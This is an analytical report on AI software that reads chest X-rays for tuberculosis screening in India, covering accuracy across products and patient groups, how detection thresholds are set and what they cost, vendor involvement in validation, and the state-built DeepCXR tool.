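With each product's threshold set to catch 90% of cases, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. CAD4TB had the highest, and qXR and Insight CXR also passed WHO's 70% target. In a clinic where 228 of every 1,000 patients have tuberculosis, about the share in this study, each of the seven products would find 205 cases. CAD4TB would also flag about 205 people without the disease, and the weakest product would flag 533. A laboratory using the weakest product would therefore run over 300 more tests per 1,000 patients than one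 using CAD4TB, to find the same number of cases.

The lowest figure in that range, 30.9%, is new. An earlier version of the analysis covered five products and 3,927 people, and specificity ranged from 64.8% for Genki to 73.8% for CAD4TB, with DrAid at 67.9%. The later version added InferRead and Radify, the two products that had done worst in Delhi, so the 30.9% almost certainly belongs to one of them. InferRead is also one of the six products that met WHO's standard in 2025. WHO may have tested a different version, and it certainly used different films, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But a programme considering InferRead has good reason to ask for results on the exact version it would get.

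The Indian partner was Christian Medical College in Vellore, Tamil Nadu. A single CAD4TB threshold applied to all seven countries caught fewer than 90% of the Indian cases. Lowering the threshold to catch 90% of cases in each country reduced specificity to between 64% and 68% in India, the Philippines and Uganda. CAD4TB, which had the best overall result, therefore narrowly missed the target among the Indian patients.

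This study used version 4 of qXR, which had an AUC between 0.80 and 0.82, while version 3 had an AUC of 0.88 in Delhi. The patients, countries and laboratory tests also differed, so the lower AUC doesn't show that the update made the software worse. To measure an update's effect, researchers have to run both versions on the same films.

CAD4TB returned an error or an invalid result for 91 films and DrAid for 111, and the researchers included only people with a valid score from every product. That keeps the comparison fair but leaves out part of a clinic's work, because someone still has to read those films or take new ones.

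A comparison from Vietnam gives a different view of Genki. In *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, researchers set each product's threshold to match a human reader's sensitivity, then compared specificity against a molecular test. Six products performed as well as an expert reader, including qXR and DeepTek's Genki. The seven-country team also found Genki more specific in Vietnam than overall. The Vietnamese researchers noticed that the make of X-ray machine affected some products, which is one reason a ranking may not hold in another programme, even for the same version.

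### Women, people with HIV and people treated before

A single sensitivity figure can hide a group that the software often misses. At Manipal, 75% of the tuberculosis patients were men. If software caught 92% of the men and 84% of the women in a population with that mix, overall sensitivity would be 90%, and the study would report that the product met the target.

The seven-country team found this pattern. With one threshold for everybody, CAD4TB missed more cases among women and people with HIV, and it made more false flags among men and people who had had tuberculosis before. The other products showed broadly the same weaknesses. The researchers then gave each group its own threshold, low or high enough to catch 90% of its cases. In the earlier version of the analysis, this was the result for CAD4TB:

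| Group | Specificity at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 73.8% |
| Men | 73.0% |
| Women | 63.8% |
| People with past tuberculosis | 58.2% |
| People with HIV | 46.0% |

A separate threshold for women can stop the software from missing their cases, but it also produces more false positives. Insight CXR did best for women, at 68.8%, just under the target. Among people with HIV, the best product, qXR, reached only 53%.

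The last two groups are difficult to screen, and changing the threshold cannot fix this. People with HIV often have few bacteria in their lungs and little visible on an X-ray, while former patients may have lifelong scars that can be mistaken for active disease. In the Vietnamese comparison, most of the 12 products were significantly less accurate in people with past tuberculosis. At Manipal, the AUC of qXR rose from 0.81 to 0.83 when the researchers excluded known former patients from the comparison group. Human readers also struggle with these X-rays, so this weakness alone is not a reason to return to human reading.

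In the final results from Worodria and colleagues, people aged 50 and over were another group for whom a separate threshold did not solve the problem. This is a serious limitation for screening camps, because older people have had more time to develop lung scars and other lung diseases.

How far these findings apply to India depends on the group. Of the 505 participants with HIV, 95% lived in South Africa, Uganda or Tanzania, so the study provides very little evidence about Indians with HIV. The diabetes findings are more relevant, because about 90% of the participants known to have diabetes came from India, the Philippines and Vietnam. The software was nearly as accurate for them as for everyone else, and CAD4TB had a specificity of 69% at the common threshold. This result is useful in India, where over a third of the tuberculosis patients at Manipal had diabetes.

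The study probably understates the problem of recent lung damage, because it excluded anyone who had finished tuberculosis treatment in the previous 12 months. Many of those patients have such damage, and a real clinic would see them.

### Children

WHO's recommendation starts at age 15, but the Delhi researchers also tested the software on 159 patients aged 6 to 16. qXR had an AUC of 0.95, higher than in adults, and again did as well as the radiologist. CAD4TB, Insight CXR, DrAid and Genki had AUCs of at least 0.90.

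These figures are surprisingly good. *Advancing CAD for Paediatric Tuberculosis on Chest X Rays*, a summary of a 2025 review by DuPont, Castro and colleagues (*Computer-Aided Reading of Chest Radiographs for Pediatric Tuberculosis*), reports that the software performs less well in children than in adults and that its performance varies with age. The software also did worse on the children's films from four African countries.

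Much of the gap probably comes from the reference standard. Young children rarely cough up sputum, and what they produce often contains few bacteria, so laboratories confirm only a minority of their cases. *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* reports on a group of children in a high-burden setting. Laboratory tests found tuberculosis in 8% of them, while doctors diagnosed it in 50% using their overall judgement. Human readers of the chest X-rays caught 31% of the laboratory-confirmed cases and 19% of the cases diagnosed by doctors' judgement.

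The Delhi result concerns the 39 children in the study with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. Many of them were probably older children with the adult form of the disease, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. The children without tuberculosis had also had less time than adults to develop lung scars, which would make the two groups easier to tell apart. The study included no children under six, although the youngest children are the hardest to diagnose.

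A study can include unconfirmed cases if it accepts a doctor's diagnosis. *Contribution of artificial intelligence to the imaging diagnosis of pediatric pulmonary tuberculosis*, by researchers in Rio de Janeiro, covers patients from birth to 14 and uses the final diagnosis made after two months of follow-up. This is partly circular because the doctors considered the X-ray, among other evidence, so the software's measured accuracy partly reflects its agreement with how they read it.

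The Delhi estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 39 cases. If a product detected 35 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 76% to 97%. The result justifies a larger Indian study, especially in children under ten, but it is not strong enough evidence for sending a child home because of a low score.

### Who runs the study

DecXpert, a newer Indian product, is a useful case for considering what counts as independent validation. The pulmonary medicine department of PGI, a public teaching hospital in Lucknow, developed it with the start-up Dectrocel, according to Hindustan Times' *PGI's DecXpert to help rapid detection of TB* (2024). *A multicentre study to evaluate the diagnostic performance of a novel CAD* (Nath, Hashim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1.4 on data from 4,363 people at 12 primary health centres and one large hospital in northern India.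 Measured against a molecular test, its sensitivity was 88% and its specificity 85%.

The DecXpert study is one of the stronger Indian studies on three of the four questions. It names the software version, uses a laboratory reference standard and includes ordinary primary care. But the people who tested DecXpert had also built it. The study would lack independence even if no company had taken part, because a hospital department that has spent years on a tool wants it to succeed.

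A developer's involvement in a study can affect the result without any dishonesty. Researchers have to decide which X-rays are too blurred to use, how to handle patients whose laboratory results are doubtful, and whether to set the threshold before or after looking at the data. Each decision can shift the figures by a few points, and a researcher who hopes for a good result may find the favourable choice more reasonable. The developer can also decline to publish a study that goes badly.

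Press coverage can exaggerate the result further. Hindustan Times reported that DecXpert detects tuberculosis with "about 95% accuracy". Accuracy usually means the share of all patients a test classifies correctly, which always lies between sensitivity and specificity. With 88% sensitivity and 85% specificity, DecXpert could not reach 95% accuracy in any group of patients, so the newspaper's figure must come from other data or another measure. The newspaper also reported that a "global WHO team" in the United Kingdom had acknowledged the study, but this is neither a WHO recommendation nor a WHO evaluation.

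The Bihar study of photographed films is a vendor's study in that Qure.ai employees co-wrote it with researchers from Johns Hopkins University and Innovators in Health, a non-profit organisation in Bihar. It tested whether qXR reads a phone photograph of a film as well as it reads the original digital file. For people the panel considered positive, agreement with the radiologists was 92.2% on the files and 90.8% on the photographs. For the rest, it was 82.1% and 79.2%. The researchers reported no statistically significant differences in the software's output.

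The study's results support a weaker conclusion. The researchers had decided before starting that a difference of 5 percentage points would matter clinically. For people the panel considered negative, the margin of error on the difference ran from about zero to 5.9 points, so a clinically important loss remained possible. The AUC also showed a small but statistically significant fall in the main comparison, from 0.951 to 0.937. The software gave different yes-or-no answers for the file and the photograph in 9.5% of patients, or about 121 people. The totals hardly moved because the changes from yes to no and from no to yes nearly cancelled out, but each of those people would have received a different decision depending on which image was used. One of the two main radiologists gave different answers for the file and the photograph more often than the software did.

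The films were also better than those in many rural clinics. Staff at four private X-ray centres took digital images, which the project printed and then photographed on a light box in a dark room. In 2025 Dr Vijayan of Qure.ai told Science Chronicle that an "internal validation" had found no significant difference between digital and analogue X-rays. The Bihar study included no X-rays from old analogue machines, so it cannot confirm this finding for them. Outsiders cannot assess the internal validation until Qure.ai publishes it.

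There is still a good case for letting vendors take part. Few outsiders would have tested the photograph feature so early, and the Qure.ai staff who did published enough detail for readers to find the weaknesses. Vendors know which image formats their software needs and can spot a faulty installation that would worsen its results. They also provide money and staff to programmes short of both. For example, DeepTek employees wrote up the Tamil Nadu screening programme with the state's health department, and without them the data might not have been published. Counting only fully independent studies would leave Indian health officials with very little evidence from their own programmes.

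It is hard to say how much vendors' involvement inflates results. Qure.ai had reported an AUC of 0.93 for telling normal X-rays from abnormal ones, while Nash and colleagues found 0.87. For individual findings, such as fluid around the lung, their figures were similar to the company's or slightly lower. Some of the difference may be due to the very sick patients at Manipal. The gap is large enough that a buyer should expect somewhat lower performance than the company reports, but it does not prove that the company's testing was unfair.

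A study's independence depends more on what the vendor did than on whether its name appears on the paper. At Manipal, the researchers sent anonymised X-rays to Qure.ai, which ran the software itself and emailed back the scores in a spreadsheet. But the company did not know which patients had tuberculosis, and it had no part in the study's design or analysis. None of the X-rays had been used to train qXR, which might otherwise have recognised patterns it had learned from them.

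In the seven-country study, FIND ran the products on its own server, so the developers never had the images. They contributed only free use of their software. However, FIND also ran the evaluation behind WHO's list, so a mistake in how it installs or runs a product could affect both results. A programme that wants a fully separate check would need someone else to run the software.

An Indian state could copy the Manipal arrangement cheaply, even if the vendor wants to take part. The state would keep the laboratory results, fix the software version and threshold in writing, and have the company score the X-rays without knowing which patients had tuberculosis. State staff or a local medical college would then compare the scores with the laboratory results.

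## Who sets the threshold and what it costs

A validation study can report accuracy at every threshold, but a screening camp has to use one. Changing the threshold changes how many cases the software misses and how many people are sent for laboratory tests. Choosing it is a policy decision about health and public money, even when nobody treats it as one, because it determines how many tests a programme will run to find one more person with tuberculosis.

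### The price of thirty more cases

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a programme X-rays 100,000 people, of whom 600 have tuberculosis. It can choose between two thresholds:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
| Specificity | 90% | 75% |
| People with tuberculosis flagged | 540 | 570 |
| People with tuberculosis missed | 60 | 30 |
| People without tuberculosis flagged | 9,940 | 24,850 |
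| Confirmatory tests | 10,480 | 25,420 |

The lower threshold finds 30 more cases and requires 14,940 more tests, or 498 for each extra case. The average rises only from 19 tests per case to 45, so it understates the testing needed to find each extra case. WHO's April 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, budgets $13 for a molecular test. At that price, testing costs an average of about $250 per case at the higher threshold and $580 at the lower one, but about $6,500 for each of the 30 extra cases.

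The number of extra tests depends on how common the disease is. If *p* is the share of people who have it, then:

extra tests per extra case = 1 + ((1 − p) / p) × (fall in specificity / rise in sensitivity)

At the camp, this is 1 + (0.994 / 0.006) × (0.15 / 0.05) = 498 tests per extra case. In a chest clinic where 20% of patients have tuberculosis, the same change in accuracy would require only 13. A low threshold can therefore make sense in a clinic but be very wasteful at a camp.

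Under WHO's 2025 targets, at least 5% of people sent for a confirmatory test should have tuberculosis. The higher threshold meets this target, at 5.2%, but the lower one does not, at 2.2%. If 1% of people without the disease falsely tested positive on the confirmatory test, using the lower threshold would find 30 more cases but also put about 149 more people without tuberculosis on treatment.

With a higher threshold, the software misses more people with tuberculosis, who may get sicker and infect others. WHO's toolkit includes the cost of every test but not the cost of a missed case, so a higher threshold will always look cheaper on its cost figures alone.

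Indian camps have some protection against missed cases. The Central TB Division's *Installation and operational guidance on ultraportable handheld x-ray device (HHXray)* (2023) tells staff to collect sputum from anyone who has symptoms or a suggestive X-ray. Where staff follow this guidance, a person with a cough is tested even if the AI score is low. The threshold therefore matters most for people without symptoms, who made up 42.6% of the cases in the national survey.

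### WHO's calibration toolkit

The toolkit is for programmes that have already chosen their software and need to know where to set the threshold. It contains a study protocol, a data form and a guide to an online calculator.

The programme first decides where it will use the software, because a threshold that works for hospital patients may not work in a village. A state that uses the software in both settings may need two studies. Researchers then recruit people aged 15 and over from the chosen setting, X-ray them all, and collect one or two sputum samples from each. Even people with very low scores give sputum, so the study can count the cases the software misses. If good records exist, researchers can instead select past patients with and without tuberculosis who have both a digital X-ray and a laboratory result.

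A standard formula gives the number of people with tuberculosis that the study needs, where *S* is the expected sensitivity and 0.05 is the margin of error:

n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / 0.05²

For a sensitivity of 90%, a study needs 138 people with tuberculosis, and for 80% it needs 246. At 90%, a study based on records also needs 138 people without the disease, for a total of 276. A study that recruits everyone who comes needs 138 divided by the prevalence, which is 690 people in a clinic where 20% have tuberculosis and 27,600 in a community where 0.5% do.

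WHO warns that the second design may become too expensive where prevalence is below about 1%. Prevalence in general screening is below that level in Delhi and far below it in Kerala. WHO suggests using X-rays from recent prevalence surveys instead. Those from India's 2019–21 survey would be an obvious place to start if researchers can still get digital copies.

The standard spreadsheet has required columns for each person's identity number, software score and laboratory result, and optional columns for age group, past tuberculosis, HIV, diabetes and smoking. The paper form also has a field for sex, but the spreadsheet does not, so a programme must add a column to check how well the software works for women. Staff upload the file and enter the size of the population, the prevalence and the price of a test. The calculator then shows sensitivity, specificity, missed cases, false flags and cost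 for every possible threshold.

The programme still has to choose a threshold. In WHO's fictional example of a prison service, a threshold of 10 out of 100 misses only 14 cases but costs $1.8 million in tests, while a threshold of 99 costs about $63,000 but misses 93% of cases. The margin of error of ±5 percentage points also limits how precisely anyone can set the threshold.

### Adjusting the threshold during screening

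Many programmes lack the time and staff for such a study. The Stop TB Partnership's 2021 guide describes methods that need less of both. A programme can start with a rough threshold and a target, give confirmatory tests to a sample of people, adjust the threshold, and repeat the cycle with all the data collected so far. A cruder method is to move the threshold by 0.05 or 0.1 when results look wrong, for instance when many people with low scores turn out to have tuberculosis. The guide does not generally recommend keeping the starting threshold throughout ("set and forget").

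*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked in Tondo, a very crowded district of Manila, where the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was screening residents with version 7 of CAD4TB. The team first ran the software on 641 earlier X-rays, of which radiologists had referred 35% for testing. A threshold of about 27 would have flagged the same share. The laboratory could take 30 samples a day from a camp that screened up to 87 people, also about 35%.

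The team first set the threshold at 25 to catch more cases. Within two weeks the software was flagging 37.5% of people, more than the laboratory could handle, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later they raised it again, to 32, because only 7 of 473 samples from people who scored between 28 and 31 had tested positive.

That last change saved 402 tests and would have missed 7 of 340 known cases, or one case for every 57 tests saved. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases, or 26%. Going from 50 to 60 would have been an especially poor trade-off, missing 39 more cases to save 215 tests, or fewer than six tests saved per additional case missed.

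Laboratory capacity was a more immediate limit than money. At 30 tests a day, the higher threshold in the illustration would keep Tondo's laboratory busy for 349 days and the lower one for 847. Staff worried that if results came late, patients would move away before starting treatment. When a laboratory is already full, lowering the threshold could therefore reduce the number of people treated.

The weakness of this approach is that a programme learns mostly about people who score above its threshold. The Manila team had only 53 samples from people who scored 24 to 27. One was positive, a rate no lower than among people who scored 28 to 31. The team could see what it saved by raising the threshold but knew little about what it might find by lowering it. The true share of cases missed at a threshold of 60 was probably above 26%. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a 2026 article on fairness in tuberculosis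 screening, recommends testing either everyone or a random sample of people with low scores.

### Default, national or local

Using the vendor's default takes no local research. For qXR the default is 0.5, and published studies show how differently that one number can perform:

| Setting | qXR version | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Specificity at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients, Manipal | 2 | 91% | 35% |
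| Rural north-east Nigeria | 3 | 89% | 63% |
| Community screening, Uganda | 3.2 | 79% | 95% |

The Manipal figures come from Nash and colleagues, the Nigerian figures from a study cited in *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening*, and the Ugandan figures from *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*. The table does not isolate the effect of place, because the versions and study methods differ and the Ugandan sensitivity depends on an assumption about untested people. But a programme manager who keeps the default threshold could get any of these results.

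In Uganda the default also left out many people worth testing. Staff ran about 8 tests for each positive result among people who scored 0.5 or more, and about 83 among those who scored between 0.1 and 0.5. A programme with spare laboratory capacity might well accept 83, which is far fewer than the 498 in the illustration.

A vendor's default threshold can also work well. *Validation of several TB-CAD chest-X-ray applications in individuals with presumptive TB* reports that the vendor's threshold raised sensitivity in the Delhi clinics with minimal loss of specificity. A clinic like these would have little reason to wait for its own study before using qXR. Mozambique's national programme similarly adopted 0.5 for qXR "pending local calibration", according to *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*.

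A national threshold would let officials publish the value, train everyone to use it and compare districts fairly. India would need at least one for each product. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, a Vietnamese comparison, found that matching an expert reader's sensitivity required a threshold of 44 out of 100 for qXR, 31 for Genki and 3 for Lunit's product.

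Differences in prevalence are a harder problem for a single national threshold. If lowering the threshold changed accuracy as it does in the illustration, finding each extra case would take about 560 tests at Delhi's prevalence and 2,600 at Kerala's. With one threshold for both, either Kerala would run that many tests for each extra case or Delhi would miss people it could find with far fewer.

Local thresholds can make sensitivity more even across places, but they cannot make the software better at distinguishing people with tuberculosis from those without it. In the seven-country study, CAD4TB detected only 80% of cases in Tanzania at a common threshold. A local threshold raised this to 90%, but specificity fell to 48%. In Vietnam, South Africa and Madagascar, where the software had detected more than 90% of cases at the common threshold, local thresholds reduced false positives. No threshold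 solved the problem for people with HIV or former tuberculosis patients.

India's most practical option is probably to publish a starting threshold for each product and version, with separate values for clinics and camps. States could then adjust these when their laboratory results justified it. This would keep most of the simplicity of a national threshold without requiring 27,600 people for every local study.

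### Separate thresholds for women and former patients

The researchers in the seven-country study lowered the threshold for women so that the software would catch 90% of cases in both sexes. Sung and colleagues used a different rule in Uganda, which gave women a higher threshold (0.81) than men (0.52). They chose the score at which about 2% of people in each group would test positive, so that everyone sent for a test had at least roughly that risk. The threshold was higher for women because tuberculosis was about four times as common in men.

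In their data, staff tested 500 women who scored between 0.5 and 0.8 and found 7 cases. The same number of tests on men who scored between 0.3 and 0.5 would have found about 14, at the rate seen in that group. Testing the men instead would find more people and probably prevent more infections, but it would lower the share of women's known cases that the software flags from 83% to 75%. The share for men is already 87% at a threshold of 0.5.

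Both rules can reasonably be called fair. Equal sensitivity gives a woman with tuberculosis the same chance of being found as a man with it, and equal risk gives any two people who are equally likely to be ill the same access to testing. When the disease is much more common in one group, a programme usually cannot satisfy both. Under the Ugandan rule, separate thresholds by age and sex raised estimated sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity, and thresholds by sex alone brought no clear improvement. Such a small gain is a weak reason to make tuberculosis harder to find in women. An Indian programme could instead set a minimum sensitivity for each sex and use its remaining tests wherever they find the most cases.

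It is also hard to set a threshold for people previously treated for tuberculosis. In Uganda, they made up 1.4% of the people screened but 12% of those who scored 0.5 or more. A higher threshold would reduce false flags from old scars, but it would also deny testing to people at higher risk, since previous treatment was associated with a positive test. Testing more former patients could in turn produce more false positives, because molecular tests can remain positive for many months after successful treatment.

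The Vietnamese evaluation suggests either setting a separate threshold for former patients or having an experienced reader review their X-rays. Review looks more practical at a camp because so few former patients are screened there. Readers also struggle with scarred lungs, but they can take the patient's history into account. Current software does not use such information when it calculates a score, according to *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software*.

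Age and sex are easy to record, but recording past tuberculosis and HIV depends on what people know and are willing to tell. HIV status was unknown for 45% of the Ugandan participants. Indian camps already ask about symptoms and risks before the X-ray and enter each person in Ni-kshay, the programme's patient database, so staff could apply separate thresholds. But each threshold adds work, and two products, two settings and four groups by age and sex would mean maintaining 16 of them.

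### Who decides in India

There appears to be no public record of a national threshold for any product in India, or of an official responsible for setting one. Individual Indian studies use fixed thresholds. For example, *Evaluating the Usefulness of Artificial Intelligence-based Chest X-Ray Screening* describes three public health facilities in Chhattisgarh where qXR flagged patients above a fixed score. A study's threshold does not bind the programme or show which threshold a camp in another state uses.

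The Central TB Division's 2023 guide to handheld X-ray machines shows how several offices can share the work of screening without any of them being responsible for the threshold. It names the people who store the machine, sign for its delivery, apply for its radiation licence and send the radiographer's dose badge for checking every quarter. It covers the software, which comes already installed on the laptop, much more briefly. An engineer from the X-ray supplier demonstrates the software and may take a few sample films to check that everything works, and the district tuberculosis officer signs the installation report. The guide gives no threshold and does not assign anyone to choose, check or change one.

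Camps therefore probably use whatever threshold the vendor or supplier installed, unless a state or a partner organisation asks for another. States have been free to ask. According to a Science Chronicle account that seems to date from 2023, they could use the software without an order from Delhi, but few did because they were waiting for the Central TB Division's guidance.

Some states also work closely with a vendor, as Tamil Nadu's health department did with DeepTek in the evaluation by Frederick and colleagues. A company's engineers understand their software's scores, so they can give useful advice about a threshold. But the company does not run the laboratory or answer for missed patients, so a public official should make the final choice.

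The Vietnamese evaluation notes that some products select a threshold automatically and keep adjusting it as sputum results come in. If those results come only from people the software has flagged, it has no data on the cases it missed, which was also the Manila team's problem.

### When the software changes

Even a well-chosen threshold may need resetting after a software update. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* found that scores rose significantly between two versions of the South Korean product. According to *Beyond overall accuracy*, the median score in that study rose from 0.35 to 0.61, and keeping the old threshold cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%, which meant 227 more false positives for every 1,000 people without tuberculosis. Resetting the threshold brought sensitivity back to 90%, but specificity was then not significantly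 better than the old version's.

CAD4TB changed in the other direction. Experts told the Manila team that version 7 would probably need a lower threshold than version 6, so a programme that kept its old setting would miss more cases. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* also reports very different thresholds for the two versions in South Africa and Lesotho, consistent with Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), *CAD4TB software updates*. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* reports a smaller change from version 2 to version 3 of qXR, but still recommends that programmes evaluate new versions as new products.

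A laboratory would soon notice an update like Lunit's, because samples would pile up. After an update like CAD4TB's, the laboratory would have less work, and the programme might take the higher share of positive tests as a sign of improvement. *Beyond overall accuracy* recommends that programmes prevent automatic updates, run the new version alongside the old one, reset the threshold, and keep a way to return to the old version. The comparison can begin with stored X-rays, so a state could do much of it without collecting new sputum.

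The Central TB Division's 2023 guide makes states responsible for maintenance contracts after the first two years, but it gives no instructions for software updates. There appears to be no public record of whether Indian programmes check or reset their thresholds after an update.

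## DeepCXR: a tool built and validated by the state

ICMR and its parent, the Department of Health Research, developed DeepCXR with the Institute for Plasma Research, a fusion-physics laboratory under the Department of Atomic Energy, according to ICMR's *About AI4CXR*. The tuberculosis programme pays nothing for it, and the state does not depend on a company to install the software, explain its scores or announce updates, as it would with a commercial product.

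In March 2025 Anupriya Patel, a junior health minister, told Parliament that the government had adopted AI tools "validated and recommended" by ICMR, including DeepCXR. Her answer, as reported in The Week's *AI-driven tools used for TB screening under 100-day intensified campaign* (2025), did not mention that ICMR had also helped build DeepCXR, so most people who heard it would probably have assumed that ICMR had validated someone else's tool.

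### How DeepCXR reads an X-ray

Abhishek, Chalga and Yadav describe version 1.1 of DeepCXR in a 2026 paper in the *Indian Journal of Medical Research*. The developers trained it on 54,000 chest X-rays of adults and children from 18 centres in 11 states. Of these, 36,500 were abnormal and 17,500 were normal. The images carried more than 282,000 annotations, or about five each.

DeepCXR is an ensemble, meaning it combines the results of separate models. The first model locates the lungs, including their tops, where tuberculosis often appears, and their sharp lower corners, which fluid tends to blunt. Its developers trained it on 453 X-rays with the lungs outlined by hand.

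Five more models then look for disease. A base model marks any region that looks suspicious. A second uses the measurements of the lower corners to look for fluid or thickening in the pleura, the lining around the lungs. A third looks for small nodules and faint patches that the base model could miss, and a fourth looks for patterns typical of tuberculosis or other lung diseases. The fifth divides the width of the heart by the width of the chest and reports an enlarged heart if the ratio is above 0.55. Finally, a set of rules removes some likely errors and labels the whole X-ray normal or abnormal.

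The developers added the extra models to catch more disease, but each one can also raise false alarms. If five models each wrongly flagged 5% of normal X-rays, and their errors were unrelated, at least one would flag about 23% of normal X-rays (1 − 0.95⁵). Real models share some of their errors, and the final rules remove others, so this is only an illustration of how an ensemble can be much less specific than any model in it.

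DeepCXR uses only the X-ray image. Staff at a screening camp can therefore get a result without entering a patient's age or history, but the software lacks information that would help. In older people, who are a large part of any screening campaign, the cartilage that joins the ribs to the breastbone often hardens and shows up in the image. DeepCXR can mistake this for disease because it can't take age into account, whereas a doctor who knows the patient is 70 can discount it.

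### What the outpatient study measured

For the final validation, the researchers collected 13,927 X-rays from people who came to the general medicine and chest clinics of the participating centres. Sensitivity was 92.2% (confidence interval 91.6% to 92.7%) and specificity 77.4% (76.1% to 78.6%). The study's large size, prospective design and blinding are strengths.

But these figures describe how well DeepCXR separates abnormal X-rays from normal ones, which is the task Abhishek and colleagues set it. Their abstract does not give the reference standard, but the confidence intervals are a strong clue to it, because an interval's width depends on how many people it is based on. Applying the sample-size formula in WHO's calibration toolkit to the widths gives about 9,100 X-rays for sensitivity and about 4,300 for specificity. The total is close to 13,927, and rounding in the published intervals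 explains the difference. Roughly two thirds of the outpatients therefore counted as positive. No ordinary clinic has that much tuberculosis, so the positives were almost certainly people whose X-rays expert readers had called abnormal for any reason, including pneumonia, tumours, old scars and enlarged hearts.

This fits the developers' earlier plans. The International Telecommunication Union's *FG-AI4H Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on tuberculosis (TG-TB)* (2023), which ICMR scientists helped to edit, proposes that two experienced readers label each image and a third settle any disagreement. It also proposes first separating normal X-rays from abnormal ones, then distinguishing tuberculosis from other diseases.

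Sorting X-rays in this way is useful because a patient with a tumour or pneumonia also needs a doctor, and a rural clinic without a radiologist might miss either condition. But an official could mistake 92.2% and 77.4% for tuberculosis figures and wrongly conclude that DeepCXR has met WHO's 2014 minimum of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for a triage test.

### How one tool can have two sets of figures

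In September 2026, Raval, Parmar and colleagues presented figures for tuberculosis itself at a health economics conference in Bangkok, in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray (DeepCXR) for Pulmonary Tuberculosis Screening*. They adjusted unpublished validation data from ICMR to a culture test. On this basis, DeepCXR had a sensitivity of 85.9% and a specificity of 62.6%, compared with 87.0% and 89.0% for radiologists.

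Both sets of figures can be correct. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 150 have tuberculosis, and suppose their X-rays look like this:

| | People | Flagged by DeepCXR |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, abnormal X-ray | 136 | 126 |
| Tuberculosis, normal-looking X-ray | 14 | 3 |
| No tuberculosis, but another abnormality | 181 | 167 |
| No tuberculosis, normal X-ray | 669 | 151 |
| Total | 1,000 | 447 |

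In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, DeepCXR flags 293 of the 317 abnormal X-rays and passes 529 of the 683 normal ones, which matches the sensitivity of about 92% and specificity of about 77% in the journal paper. It also flags 129 of the 150 people with tuberculosis and passes 532 of the 850 without it, which matches the 86% and 63% in the economic analysis. The two studies may have used different patients or thresholds, but their figures are compatible if about a fifth of the patients without tuberculosis have something else wrong on their X-rays, which would not be unusual.

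The 167 people in the third row account for most of the change in specificity. Flagging them is correct when the task is to find abnormal X-rays, but a false positive when the task is to find tuberculosis. A radiologist who sees an enlarged heart will report that, not tuberculosis, which probably explains much of the radiologists' higher specificity.

Measured against culture, DeepCXR falls short of both parts of the 2014 target and of WHO's 2025 minimum of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity for a screening test used alone. Several commercial products did better in the seven-country comparison by Worodria and colleagues, where CAD4TB had a specificity of 73.5% at 90% sensitivity. The patients were different, so these results are only roughly comparable with DeepCXR's.

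Most people at a village camp have clear lungs, so false alarms on normal X-rays matter most there. DeepCXR wrongly flagged 22.6% of normal X-rays in the outpatient study. At the same rate, in a camp that screened 1,000 people, 5 of them with tuberculosis, it would flag about 4 of the 5 and at least 225 others. Roughly one flagged person in 53 would have the disease, compared with WHO's target of one in 20. DeepCXR may do better at camps, because healthy villagers' X-rays may be easier to read than normal ones from a chest clinic, but only a study at camps can settle this. The ITU document promised community studies as well as hospital ones, but the final validation published in the journal covers only hospital outpatients.

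### The saving and the extra tests

Raval and colleagues fed their accuracy figures into a model of 1,000 people screened at health facilities, with tuberculosis in 15% of them:

| | DeepCXR | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis flagged | 129 | 131 |
| People without tuberculosis flagged | 318 | 94 |
| Total flagged | 447 | 225 |
| Screening cost | INR 247,747 | INR 299,077 |

DeepCXR saves INR 51,330, or about INR 51 per person, and misses 1.7 more cases. On these figures alone, a programme saves about INR 30,000 for each extra case it misses.

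DeepCXR also flags 222 more people. If each of them needs a confirmatory test that the model did not count, the saving disappears once a test costs more than INR 231, or about $3. The abstract does not say whether the total of INR 247,747 includes these tests. Even if the X-rays and software were free, that total would leave at most INR 554 for each of the 447 people flagged. WHO's calibration toolkit budgets $13 for a molecular test, or roughly INR 960 at the 2021 exchange rate, so the model can't have included one at that price for everyone flagged. At most it included a much cheaper test, such as microscopy.

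When the cost of molecular tests, at INR 960 each, is included for both DeepCXR and the radiologist, DeepCXR would cost about INR 162,000 more per 1,000 people and find slightly fewer cases. India may pay less than $13 per test, but it would have to pay less than a quarter of that for DeepCXR to still save money.

This gap is common in the field. *Mapping the Current Economic Evidence on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Tuberculosis* (2026), a review of economic studies, found little evidence on how many confirmatory tests particular thresholds require, though it judged the software likely to be cost-effective. Raval and colleagues conclude that DeepCXR's value depends partly on what happens after the X-ray. ICMR's website calls the tool "cost-effective" without this qualification.

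A state could avoid many of the extra tests by asking a radiologist to review the flagged X-rays, as ICMR suggests. The radiologist would read 447 images instead of 1,000, and no more than 94 people without tuberculosis would go on to a laboratory test. But the software and the radiologist each miss some cases, and only patients flagged by both would be tested. The programme would still find about 129 cases if the two missed mostly the same people, but about 110 if they missed entirely different people. Raval and colleagues do not report how much the misses overlap, which a state would need to know before choosing this arrangement.

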